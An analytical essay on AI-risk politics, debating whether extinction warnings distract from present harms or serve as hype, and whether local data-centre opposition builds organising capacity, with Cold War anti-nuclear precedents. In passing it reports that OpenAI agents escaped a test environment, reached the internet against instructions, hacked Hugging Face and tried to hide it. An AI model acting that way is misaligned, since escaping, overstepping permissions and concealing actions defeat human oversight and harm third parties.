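- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate on policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps AI companies turn discussion towards future risks.
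- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future systems.

The argument's second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They found little sign of the effect on legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, although talk of extinction had been in the news for months. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. These cases show that politicians can address present harms during a debate about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without it.

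The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers answered that they had chosen subjects that needed a summit, and that countries could best handle present harms through their own laws and existing international bodies. This defence is reasonable if governments and those bodies then deal with the harms.

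In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed measures on both present harms and extinction risk. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the building of data centres until federal safeguards exist. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union backed the bill, while building trades unions opposed it because their members want the construction work. In September Sanders announced a separate bill, with Representative Greg Casar, to ban superintelligence permanently. The two bills suggest that one office can work on both issues, but they are a poor measure of what Congress as a whole can handle, because any member can introduce a bill, while committee hearings and votes are much scarcer.

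Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published. He thinks the argument has proved wrong about coalitions as well as public opinion, because since Biden's order the "AI safety" and "AI ethics" camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

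Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, people worried about bias might want developers to spend money on removing prejudice from training data, while people worried about loss of control might think this spending useless against the danger they fear. A law could also take effect only when AI systems reach some future level of ability, leaving out the hiring software already in use. Campaigners can check a bill for this by asking which of its clauses would apply to a system on sale today.

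How much any remaining trade-off matters depends on the size of the risks. A hearing on extinction might be worth holding even if it took some time from other work, provided the chance of extinction were substantial, but if the chance were negligible, the hearing would waste time even if it took no attention from present harms. Two people who disagree about the danger will therefore keep disagreeing about whether talk of extinction is a distraction, whatever the grant figures show.

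### The charge that extinction talk is hype

Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction works as advertising for AI companies. The dispute became heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

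In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called such warnings "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". If a machine could destroy humanity, investors may conclude that it deserves a huge share of society's resources. Seymour thought that Coxon and Hubinger believed their warnings, and that this belief gave their industry a reason to keep building AI, since people who consider themselves conscientious can always say that someone worse will otherwise build it first. Similar fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind.

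Other critics are more concerned with whose views are heard. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already argued in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that much of it is too secretive or badly designed to trust.

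For unions, the most practical version of this objection concerns bargaining. Employers use the threat of replacement by AI to make workers accept lower pay, harder work and less security, according to LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, and some firms that claimed to have replaced staff later quietly rehired them or took on gig workers. A union that tells the public AI will soon outperform people at everything may find employers using that claim against it in negotiations. But if the software can do the job, a union that calls it hype will leave its members unprepared.

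Exaggeration can also be dangerous if it makes people trust AI too much. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who used a chatbot to write up the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support an armed boarding before officials discovered the error. Marcetic argues from this that people fixated on superintelligence are forgetting the harm that flawed AI does now. Yet, as he points out, a war between the United States and China could go nuclear. His best example of a present harm is therefore also a catastrophic risk, and a rule requiring people to check AI-written intelligence would reduce both the present harm and the risk of catastrophe.

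The claim that extinction talk helps companies make money is harder to establish. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Uuk, a co-author, is hardly neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. But their point about regulation has held up fairly well. The warnings of 2026 came as two members of Congress were proposing to ban the product the leading companies were racing to build.

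Seymour also attacked the theory behind the warnings. He argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that researchers who talk about its "goals" are describing regularities in its output as if they were causes. This may be right as philosophy of mind, but a model's behaviour can harm people whether or not it has goals. Weeks before he wrote, OpenAI had disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

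### Phillips's reply

Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answered the critics from within the left, a day after Seymour's article appeared in the same magazine. By then, many left-wing writers had settled on the view that AI merely predicts the next word, which is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* documents this view with passages from *The Nation* and *The New Republic*.

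Phillips concedes that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, came to nothing. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real. False alarms make people slower to respond to a real danger, so it makes sense to examine the evidence each time.

Phillips also cites people with no obvious interest in selling AI. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has warned of systemic risk to banks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, has shifted its focus from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips argues that a reader can doubt warnings of extinction and still conclude from such sources that AI is far more dangerous than the critics allow. The institute's shift suggests that officials outside the industry take severe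 risks seriously, but moving staff from ethical concerns to catastrophic ones is also what the distraction argument predicts. Whether the shift set back work on present harms would depend on whether another part of government took over that work.

Phillips's remedy combines labour power with state regulation. In the caption to the article's main photograph, Jacobin described the question as how the two can "form a pincer movement" against AI's real dangers without treating whistleblowers as industry stooges or construction workers as class traitors. A nurses' union can refuse to let a hospital replace a nurse's judgement with software, but it can't inspect what a company is training in a data centre. A government can require that inspection, but may lack the will unless organised voters demand it.

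Writers who care little about extinction have reached a similar conclusion about power. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that AI is a series of political projects as well as a technology, so hardly any of its problems would disappear with the hype. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that managing threats ranging from job losses to security dangers will require confronting the industry's concentrated power.

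## Whether immediate campaigns build the organisations needed later

Before voters can press a government to control dangerous technology, somebody has to organise them. Chomsky expected people to reach that point by way of other struggles. A more practical version of his idea concerns organisational capacity, meaning the members, leaders, money, skills and relationships that let a group act repeatedly. A tenants' union that works only on rent may be building capacity that a campaign against nuclear war or uncontrolled AI will need later. The argument has four premises:

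1. Winnable local campaigns recruit people and train leaders.
2. The capacity lasts after the campaign ends.
3. People can turn it to another issue.
4. They have time to turn it before the danger arrives.

If all four are true, the tenants' union helps prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one, and people who worry about catastrophe have a reason to support it.

### Recruiting people and training leaders

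A council vote on a rezoning application has a date, a few named officials and a result within months. Newcomers can see what their effort achieved, and organisers find out who keeps promises, who brings friends and who can chair a meeting.

The political scientist Hahrie Han compared strong and weak local chapters of national associations in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). The strong chapters mobilised, asking many people for small acts such as signing a petition. They also organised, giving volunteers real responsibility, coaching them and building relationships among them. A volunteer who brings food to one meeting might run the next, then talk with an experienced member about what went wrong. A campaign that only mobilises can win its vote but leave little more than an email list.

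In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris traced much of the US movement's strength to Black churches and other local organisations. The churches had halls, weekly gatherings and experience in raising money, and white employers could not sack their ministers because the congregations paid them. Freeman, a political scientist, likewise writes that Montgomery's Black leaders decided on the 1955 bus boycott and organised it through the churches. Because these churches were far older than the boycott, they are better evidence for using existing organisations than for expecting a short campaign to create new ones.

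### Whether the capacity lasts

The National American Woman Suffrage Association had about two million members when American women won the vote in 1920. Its successor, the League of Women Voters, kept only a small fraction of them, because most had joined only to win the vote. The League still exists, so some capacity did survive, but far less than the association's membership would have suggested.

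The American polio charity now called March of Dimes kept more of its strength. Three years after the Salk vaccine of 1955, it turned to birth defects. Its paid staff, chapters across the country and yearly fundraising drive held volunteers together while they learned the new subject. That subject was also close to the old one, so parents who had collected money for children with polio needed little persuading to collect it for other sick children. Persuading them to campaign against nuclear war would have been much harder.

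### What the women's movement passed to the peace movement

Some kinds of capacity are easier than others to redirect to a new cause. Freeman's model of strategy includes both a group's resources and the limits on how it can use them. A union's rules may reserve its strike fund for strikes, but a member who learned public speaking on a picket line can use that skill in any campaign.

Sociologists call the passing of people, tactics, ideas or organisations from one movement to another "movement spillover". The best-known study is *Social Movement Spillover* (1994), in which Meyer and Whittier examined what the women's movement gave to the US peace movement of the 1980s, the decade of the nuclear freeze campaign. They found that peace groups took up feminist ideas and tactics, that more women led both the lobbying and the direct-action wings, and that many groups adopted feminist ways of running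 meetings without a hierarchy. Meyer and Whittier proposed four routes:

- **Coalitions.** Organisations that campaign together see each other's methods at close range.
- **Overlapping communities.** Activists in both movements shared friends and meeting places, so ideas could spread without any formal agreement.
- **Shared personnel.** A woman who had learned to run a meeting in a feminist group could use the skill in a disarmament group.
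- **Changes in the wider environment.** As the public grew used to women in leading roles, it became easier for a woman to lead a peace group, even if she had never belonged to a feminist one.

The second premise is less demanding if these routes work, because an organisation can close and still have passed on its people and methods. But the peace movement received mostly people and methods, so this case gives a disarmament group little reason to expect to inherit a feminist organisation's whole membership and budget. A single case of clear influence also can't show how often such influence occurs. In the 1990s the sociologist Minkoff set out to test the common belief that the civil rights movement opened the way for the women's, student and gay rights movements. Minkoff called the belief plausible but found that nobody had systematically modelled it. Movements can rise together because they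 respond to the same social changes, without one having built the other.

A more recent transfer is easier to observe. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes climate campaigners who found new energy in local fights against data centres as national climate action stalled. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive climate protest, gave more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups planning campaigns on data centres and AI, according to *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* (Common Dreams, 2026). Skills and money evidently moved from one issue to the other within months. As with the polio charity, the new issue was close to the old one, because data centres use a lot of power, often from burning gas.

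### Local opposition to AI data centres

Data centres house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Opposition to them is a useful test of whether immediate campaigns build the organisations needed later, because it consists mostly of winnable local campaigns and concerns the same companies that might one day build superintelligence.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks opposition to data centers in the United States. It publishes its figures in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q1 2026* (2026). The figures also appear in reporting by S&P Global and in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

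| Period | Active groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-year count | 142 in 24 states | not stated | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | not stated | 20 | $100 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 in 49 states | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 in 49 states | 45 | $68 billion |

The number of groups is approximate. In January 2026 S&P Global gave Data Center Watch's figure as at least 188, but the project later put the total at the end of 2025 at 396, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the apparent growth may come from better counting. The dollar figures also combine blocked and delayed projects. In the first count, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed the other $46 billion.

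The political results are clearer. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reports that New York passed a statewide moratorium in June. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), more than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans by November, and voters then passed 40 of the 41 restrictive measures on ballots in 13 states.

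Data centre construction has nevertheless continued at close to record levels. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which relies on satellite images, found that developers began work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, but that October was the second-biggest month on record. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, compared with 65 already operating. The slowdown may come later, because nine states with 41% of planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Most of those pledges affect projects that developers have not started.

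*How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) gives the best evidence on who is taking part. It draws on interviews with 25 participants between July and September. Many had never tried to influence local government. They learned to request public records, record hearings, share documents and turn out their neighbours through private group chats. Some groups scheduled karaoke nights to keep everyone from becoming discouraged at once. This is close to what Han means by organising, and it supports the first premise well, though 25 people can't represent the more than 800 groups.

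The participants cross party lines. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans polled in March 2026 would oppose an AI data centre where they lived, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Total opposition varied little by age, race, education or income. A later poll by a different firm may show the first signs of a partisan split. Republican support for a nearby data centre rose from 23% in August to 34% in the autumn, according to *The Ultimate Arc of Outrage Resources Guide* (Schuller, 2026), which was written for developers.

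Methods have also spread quickly between countries. A Spanish activist told NPR's *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (2026) that she had planned a week-long awareness campaign in her home town. She later took part in protests coordinated across 15 countries. After British campaigners crowdfunded a successful court case, Spanish groups copied them and raised the money for their own in a week.

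It is harder to judge how long this capacity will last. The number of groups barely rose between March and June 2026, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. The Climate Emergency Fund wrote in Common Dreams that local groups lack staff to maintain momentum between hearings, trainers for newcomers, lawyers for when developers sue, and links from one fight to the next. The fund was asking other donors for money, so it had a motive to stress the shortage. But Totoni and colleagues also found that groups had not yet formed statewide networks, and that people who called their governor or legislators often felt ignored.

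### Opposition to the site and opposition to the technology

A resident who objects to a data centre's noise may be content if the company builds it two counties away. Her neighbour may want fewer data centres anywhere because he thinks AI will take his job. A campaign on catastrophic AI risk has more to offer the neighbour, so the data-centre movement's usefulness to that campaign depends partly on how many people in it share his view.

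Most opponents give reasons related to the site. When Gallup asked them in April 2026, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, 16% mentioned pollution, and about a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life. A similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

Fortune reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, but this does not mean the rest oppose AI. People can fear for their own water before any developer arrives. In August 2026, officials in Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031 because local water was limited, although nobody had proposed a project there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

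The difference also affects what counts as success. If a moratorium in an Indiana town leads a company to build in India instead, the town has won, but a system trained in India could escape human control just as easily. Kelley (2026) supports the movement but complains in *Globalize the Resistance to AI* that it has done little to slow AI. He cites a $15 billion data centre that Google began in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state offered cheap land and subsidies, so American protests may be only part of the reason Google chose it. Delays and extra costs could still slow a developer, especially if opposition spreads to the alternative sites.

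Some campaigners oppose data centres because they object to AI. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), in the Trotskyist newspaper Workers Vanguard, argues that people oppose data centres because doing so is one of the few practical ways to act against AI. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) attributes the moratoriums to people who have no other influence over the technology. It also predicts that most people who fight over AI will care less about AI itself than about how it affects their existing political aims.

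That prediction matters because people can strongly oppose AI and still reject the idea that it threatens human survival. Workers Vanguard treats AI executives' warnings of extinction as a way for them to keep control of the technology. *It's time to confront big tech's AI offensive* (Reports from the Economic Front, 2025) called for unions and communities to resist AI companies together, but denied that there was a clear path from generative AI to systems that could operate autonomously. That denial has been hard to defend since OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in 2026. *Down With Data Centers*, a call in Common Dreams for protests in at least 30 countries in January 2027, opposes AI as a whole because of its effects on jobs, surveillance, war and the climate, but its complaints do not include extinction caused by a system that escapes human control.

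One campaign in Ypsilanti, Michigan, comes closer to the shift that the capacity argument predicts. Organisers wrote in CounterPunch's *How to Stop a Data Center* (2026) that a sticker campaign had grown into a group of hundreds and had links to other local fights and to "AI resistance networks internationally". They listed existential concerns and opposition to nuclear weapons among their supporters' motives. But Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was a partner in the proposed data centre, so the project was already linked to a catastrophic risk. Organisers elsewhere will seldom have such an obvious connection.

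Groups that campaign directly on AI's catastrophic risks seem to have found recruits by other routes. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes a London meeting of a direct-action group with about 300 members. Attendees included a former climate protester, a campaigner with experience of the anti-nuclear movement, and a bartender who had never taken direct action and joined because the summer's AI news alarmed her. The first two show that campaigns can share people, but they came from older movements. PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation.

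Some of the people Totoni and colleagues interviewed did look beyond their own town, to executives "hyping up this whole AI superintelligence". The phrase suggests disbelief more than fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. That is a good reason to recruit through immediate harms, but it also means that organisers may have trouble persuading those recruits to work on extinction later.

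So far, the data-centre movement is much better evidence for the first premise than for the third. Most of its groups are less than two years old, and some may yet take up wider risks. An organiser who wants them to do so will probably need to make the connection for them, for example by asking a statewide network to demand safety inspections of the AI systems that a new data centre will run.

### How much time there is

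Suppose a group of campaigners starts with local fights and hopes eventually to win a law against dangerous AI. They might need one year to win a first campaign and train leaders, two to join the local groups into statewide networks, and two more to form a national federation with staff and a budget. If members then spend a year debating whether to take up AI and two years campaigning for the law, the whole effort takes eight years. An established union can skip the first five and might finish in three.

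These periods are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on when people expect the danger. Suppose the chance that dangerous AI arrives is the same every year, and that it is as likely as not to have arrived after *m* years. The chance that a law passed in year *t* comes first is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*m*:

| Route to the law | Even chance of arrival within 5 years | Even chance of arrival within 25 years |
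|---|---|---|
| New federation, 8 years | 33% | 80% |
| New federation at high speed, 5 years | 50% | 87% |
| Established union, 3 years | 66% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the campaign wins on schedule, which is generous. Even so, with the longer expectation, building from nothing lowers the chance of being in time by only 12 percentage points compared with using an established union. With the shorter one, it halves that chance. Coxon warned in 2026 that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and anyone who thinks that likely can't wait for a tenants' group to become a national federation.

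The data-centre movement gives some reason to hope that organisations can be built quickly. It had hundreds of groups and a statewide moratorium within about a year of becoming prominent, so the table includes a faster route. However, people organised quickly because a developer wanted to build near their homes, or might soon want to. Catastrophic AI risk gives people no similar local event, such as a rezoning notice, to organise around. The industry is organising too. Brookings reports that people who finance AI development are spending more on politics, partly because the local movement could come to shape national policy. One of their committees, Leading the Future, began with $140 million.

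The timing objection is much weaker for nuclear war. At the illustrative chance of 0.5% a year used earlier, there is about a 96% chance of no war in the next eight years, and the risk of war in later years will still be worth reducing. Harm from climate change builds up gradually, so a movement that arrives late can still prevent some of the warming.

Defenders of the capacity argument can reply that people who are short of time should turn to organisations that already exist. Montgomery's Black residents could begin their boycott four days after the police arrested Rosa Parks because the churches and civic groups that organised it were already meeting. A nurses' union already has a scheduled convention, branches in hundreds of hospitals and members who answer its messages. PauseAI can attract people quickly when the news is frightening, but it needs money and staff to keep them. A commenter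 on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI would tell volunteers that its funds would last only until October.

The reply is convincing about speed, but it assumes that members will agree to take up a new cause. Montgomery's churchgoers already suffered on segregated buses, so nobody had to persuade them that the buses were their concern. Nurses would need to hear why their union should campaign on superintelligence, and that debate could easily take three years instead of the one the example allows. Unions whose members build data centres may never agree. A group that expects danger soon would therefore do best to approach the few organisations whose members already worry about AI and ask them for one specific demand.

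Established organisations also grew to their present size because immediate causes brought people in. Unions can act quickly on AI now because earlier organisers spent decades on wages and contracts. If the danger is 25 years away, groups that are now fighting a rezoning notice may be among those able to act quickly then.

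## How civil rights leaders, doctors and unions took up nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, established organisations had to decide whether to campaign against the danger of nuclear war. Black leaders in the United States spoke and marched against nuclear weapons as part of their own movement. Doctors set up separate organisations to oppose the weapons, and unions endorsed a coalition with a single demand.

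### Black leaders and the bomb

A few days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the Reverend J. E. Elliott told his congregation in Washington that Japan being "of a darker race" did not excuse such an atrocity. Intondi's *African Americans Against the Bomb* traces Black opposition to nuclear weapons from such sermons into the 1980s and beyond. Some activists thought racism explained the choice of target. The poet Langston Hughes asked why the United States had not dropped atomic bombs on Germany or Italy. Others saw the bomb as an instrument of colonialism, because the United States got uranium from the Belgian Congo and France wanted to test its own weapon in the Sahara. Many ordinary citizens simply hoped for a more peaceful world.

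These connections gave Black organisations a reason to oppose the bomb beyond the survival interest everyone shares. They also exposed activists to the charge of helping the Soviet Union, which had adopted "peace" as a slogan. W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), helped circulate an international petition against nuclear weapons in 1950. The next year the federal government prosecuted him for failing to register as a foreign agent. The judge threw out the case, but the State Department then refused him a passport for several years.

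Lucks (2015) writes in *Martin Luther King, Jr.'s Riverside Speech and Cold War Civil Rights* that the NAACP had already dismissed Du Bois after disagreements over foreign policy. By about 1948 its leaders had stopped criticising colonialism, embraced the government's anti-communism and focused on racism at home. This approach had some success. The State Department supported the NAACP's side in the case that led the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation in 1954, partly because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad.

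Some historians think the Red Scare cut the connection between peace and Black freedom until the late 1960s. Intondi argues that the connection was damaged but survived, and the record supports him. Martin Luther King Jr. was linking disarmament to civil rights by 1957, and Bayard Rustin, a pacifist who later organised the March on Washington, led a team to Ghana to try to stop the French nuclear test. The effect of these efforts is less clear, and France exploded its bomb in 1960 anyway. Intondi's main claim is that the campaign broadened the Black freedom movement and helped to define it in terms of human rights worldwide. That describes a change in the movement's outlook and gives little evidence of its effect on the arms race.

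### King, the NAACP and Vietnam

King had opposed nuclear weapons for a decade before his speech on Vietnam, which provoked a far stronger reaction. On 4 April 1967 he told 3,000 people at Riverside Church in New York that the United States had been wrong from the start of the war and should stop bombing. Black soldiers were already dying in Vietnam, so the dispute that followed is evidence about joining two causes, but not about how people react to talk of extinction.

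Martin Luther King connected civil rights with opposition to the Vietnam War. He argued that the war was taking money from anti-poverty programmes and sending poor Black men to fight for freedoms they did not have at home. He also felt he could not preach nonviolence to young men in the cities while staying silent about his own government's violence.

Six days later the NAACP's board unanimously called any attempt to merge the civil rights and peace movements "a serious tactical mistake". "We are not a peace organization nor a foreign policy association," the board said, according to the New York Times' *N.A.A.C.P. Decries Stand of Dr. King on Vietnam* (1967). It added that dedicated groups already worked for peace, just as the NAACP worked for civil rights.

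King was furious, because he had not proposed a merger. The FBI's *Transcript of Conference Call with Stanley D. Levison* (1967), made from a wiretap, records him telling his advisers that the movement lacked the resources for one. Levison, his closest adviser, then dictated a reply for him that included the line "We do not believe in any merger". The reply said that King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), would not reduce its civil rights work but could not ignore a war that was holding that work back. But the board's fear had some basis. Levison pointed out on the call that James Bevel, an SCLC organiser on leave to work against the war, had been presenting himself as King's spokesman and calling for the two movements to fuse.

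The NAACP was therefore rejecting a merged movement, while King was defending his right to make public statements and join protests. King still drew criticism from Ralph Bunche, a Nobel laureate and NAACP director, who also objected to a merger (Sibley, 1967, *Bunche Disputes Dr. King on Peace*). In a pamphlet defending King, the SCLC (1967) said that Bunche later withdrew the criticism.

Other leaders objected to taking any position on the Vietnam War. Hall (2003), in *The response of the moderate wing of the Civil Rights Movement*, rejects the idea that they merely sold out. Roy Wilkins, the NAACP's executive director, said in 1966 that people who joined to fight for civil rights had not asked the organisation to commit them to a view on Vietnam. A. Philip Randolph, who had founded the first all-Black union, privately doubted the war, but he thought civil rights leaders had no mandate to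 campaign against it and that a mass movement could not fight on two fronts without sacrificing one. Whitney Young of the National Urban League warned King that President Johnson would not support them on civil rights unless they supported him on Vietnam.

Johnson had signed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, so Young's warning was serious. Some other resistance had little to do with tactics. Gloster Current, who ran the NAACP's branches, tended to treat members who opposed the war as part of a left-wing plot.

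### What the speech cost King

The Intercept (2018) reports that 168 newspapers denounced King the next day. The *New York Times* called the diversion of energy to Vietnam "both wasteful and self-defeating", and the *Washington Post* said he had diminished his usefulness to his cause. The *Pittsburgh Courier*, a leading Black newspaper, also condemned him. Vincent Harding, who helped draft the speech, told APM Reports that he heard racial paternalism in the coverage, as if white editors allowed King to discuss race but not foreign policy. King told his advisers that his mail ran ten to one in his favour, though people who write to a leader are not a representative sample of the public.

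A Harris poll from April 1966 gives a better idea of the risk. Four in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of civil rights groups that opposed the Vietnam War, and said such opposition made them less inclined to support civil rights. The poll asked people to predict their own reaction, so it may overstate how many changed their minds about civil rights.

The speech led Johnson to end his formal relationship with King, which had been deteriorating since 1965, when Johnson warned King not to leave the impression that he opposed the president on Vietnam. The FBI also increased its surveillance and harassment of King. APM Reports' *King's FBI File* describes a steady stream of intelligence reports on him to the White House.

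The effect on donations is the hardest to establish. King repeated to audiences the question of whether his stand on Vietnam would hurt his budget. *Dr. King's Response* (Davies, 1967) reported that he also assured donors he would not use their civil rights money for anything else. Gifts from northern liberals to the SCLC and two more militant groups had already fallen by 1966, and JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support* attributed much of the decline to accusations of antisemitism and "black racism" against some civil rights groups. Atlanta magazine's *S.C.L.C.: What's Happened to the Dream* puts the SCLC's receipts at about $2 million in each of 1963, 1965 and 1968. King's assassination in April 1968 probably brought in much of that year's money, so the 1968 figure does not show that donors had forgiven the speech. Without a figure for 1967, nobody can separate the effect of his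 stand on Vietnam from other influences on donations.

Staying out of the dispute had drawbacks too. Some NAACP branches complained that their leaders were too close to Johnson. In 1966 Current himself suggested to Wilkins that this closeness was one reason for falling membership, though he later conceded that this would be hard to prove. Access to the president helped with some problems. When Wilkins told Johnson that only nine midshipmen at the US Naval Academy were Black, Johnson had the defence secretary deal with it. But the leaders who had kept on good terms with Johnson could not prevent the House of Representatives from voting 232 to 171 in June 1967 against $10 million for a programme to help poor families with their rent.

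*When Martin Luther King Came Out Against Vietnam* (Garrow, 2017) reports that King told Levison he had been "politically unwise but morally wise". Lucks credits King with helping to turn Black opinion against the war. The NAACP and the Urban League opposed it from 1969, when doing so had become much safer. Their change of position suggests that the objection to combining the civil rights and antiwar causes depended partly on public opinion and on who was president. King might have suffered less for opposing the war if he had waited, but he would also have had less influence on people who were still undecided.

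### Doctors and the argument from treatment

Doctors could claim a say on nuclear war without pointing to a budget or a shared opponent. In 1961 a group in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), and on 31 May 1962 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its members' articles on the medical effects of a thermonuclear attack, as Miller (2018) recounts. The doctors estimated that an attack on Boston could leave about 1,700 injured people for every doctor still able to work. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each patient and worked 20 hours a day would need two weeks to see them all once, and most of the badly burned would be dead by then.

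The doctors' case ran roughly as follows:

1. After a nuclear attack, the injured would vastly outnumber the surviving doctors, hospital beds and supplies.
2. Doctors could therefore offer most of them no effective treatment.
3. Where doctors can't treat a condition, they have a duty to try to prevent it.
4. Doctors should therefore work to prevent nuclear war.

The profession largely accepted the medical part of the argument. In April 1982 the American College of Physicians' *Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents* stated that there could be "no adequate medical preparedness" for nuclear war. That view also gave doctors a reason to refuse to help plan for one. When the Pentagon asked civilian hospitals in 1980 to set aside 50,000 beds for casualties of a future war, some doctors objected that taking part would make nuclear war look survivable.

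The duty to prevent was more controversial. According to Drollette (2018), Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who revived PSR in the late 1970s, remembered journalists asking why doctors were discussing a political issue. *The nuclear arms race and the physician* (1981), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, raised a deeper objection from within medicine. It asked whether doctors had more interest or expertise in the matter than anyone else and, even if they did, in which direction they should lead on specific issues.

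The letter identified the weak point in the doctors' argument. A surgeon knows far more than a senator about burns, but she cannot use that knowledge to judge whether a new missile makes a Soviet attack more or less likely. A doctor who believes that nuclear weapons deter war can accept every medical fact in the PSR articles and still oppose disarmament. Medical authority therefore helped doctors most in rebutting claims that a country could fight a nuclear war and recover, and much less in choosing between arms control policies.

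Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, argue that doctors have an ethical obligation to help prevent nuclear war. They concede that most doctors do not see this as part of their professional duties, and that the work is unpaid, takes time from patients and research, and can damage careers. They even suggest that shaming colleagues who neglect the danger may be worthwhile, and compare this to the criticism doctors face for playing down a pandemic. The comparison is fair to a doctor who denies that nuclear war would be a medical disaster, but not to one who accepts this and disagrees about the remedy. *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, found that tensions between science and politics, together with the demands of daily practice, limited what the profession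 would do.

Most doctors who took up the cause joined a separate organisation, which avoided a fight over their profession's mandate. A doctor could belong to Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) without asking the local medical society to fund it or take an official position, and without needing patients to agree. PSR grew to about 30,000 members in the mid-1980s.

### The Nobel Peace Prize and the World Health Organization

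In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeniy Chazov, with several colleagues, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Lown described preventing nuclear war as a new province of preventive medicine, according to IPPNW's own history. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, when it had about 135,000 members in 41 countries.

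The prize also brought IPPNW the most damaging criticism it had faced. In 1973 Chazov had signed a letter attacking Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who won the Peace Prize two years later, and West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked the Nobel committee to reconsider. The problem came from the same cooperation that made IPPNW useful. Chazov was a doctor to the Soviet leadership, which gave the group access in Moscow that an organisation of dissidents could never have had, but no one could hold such a position while openly defending Sakharov.

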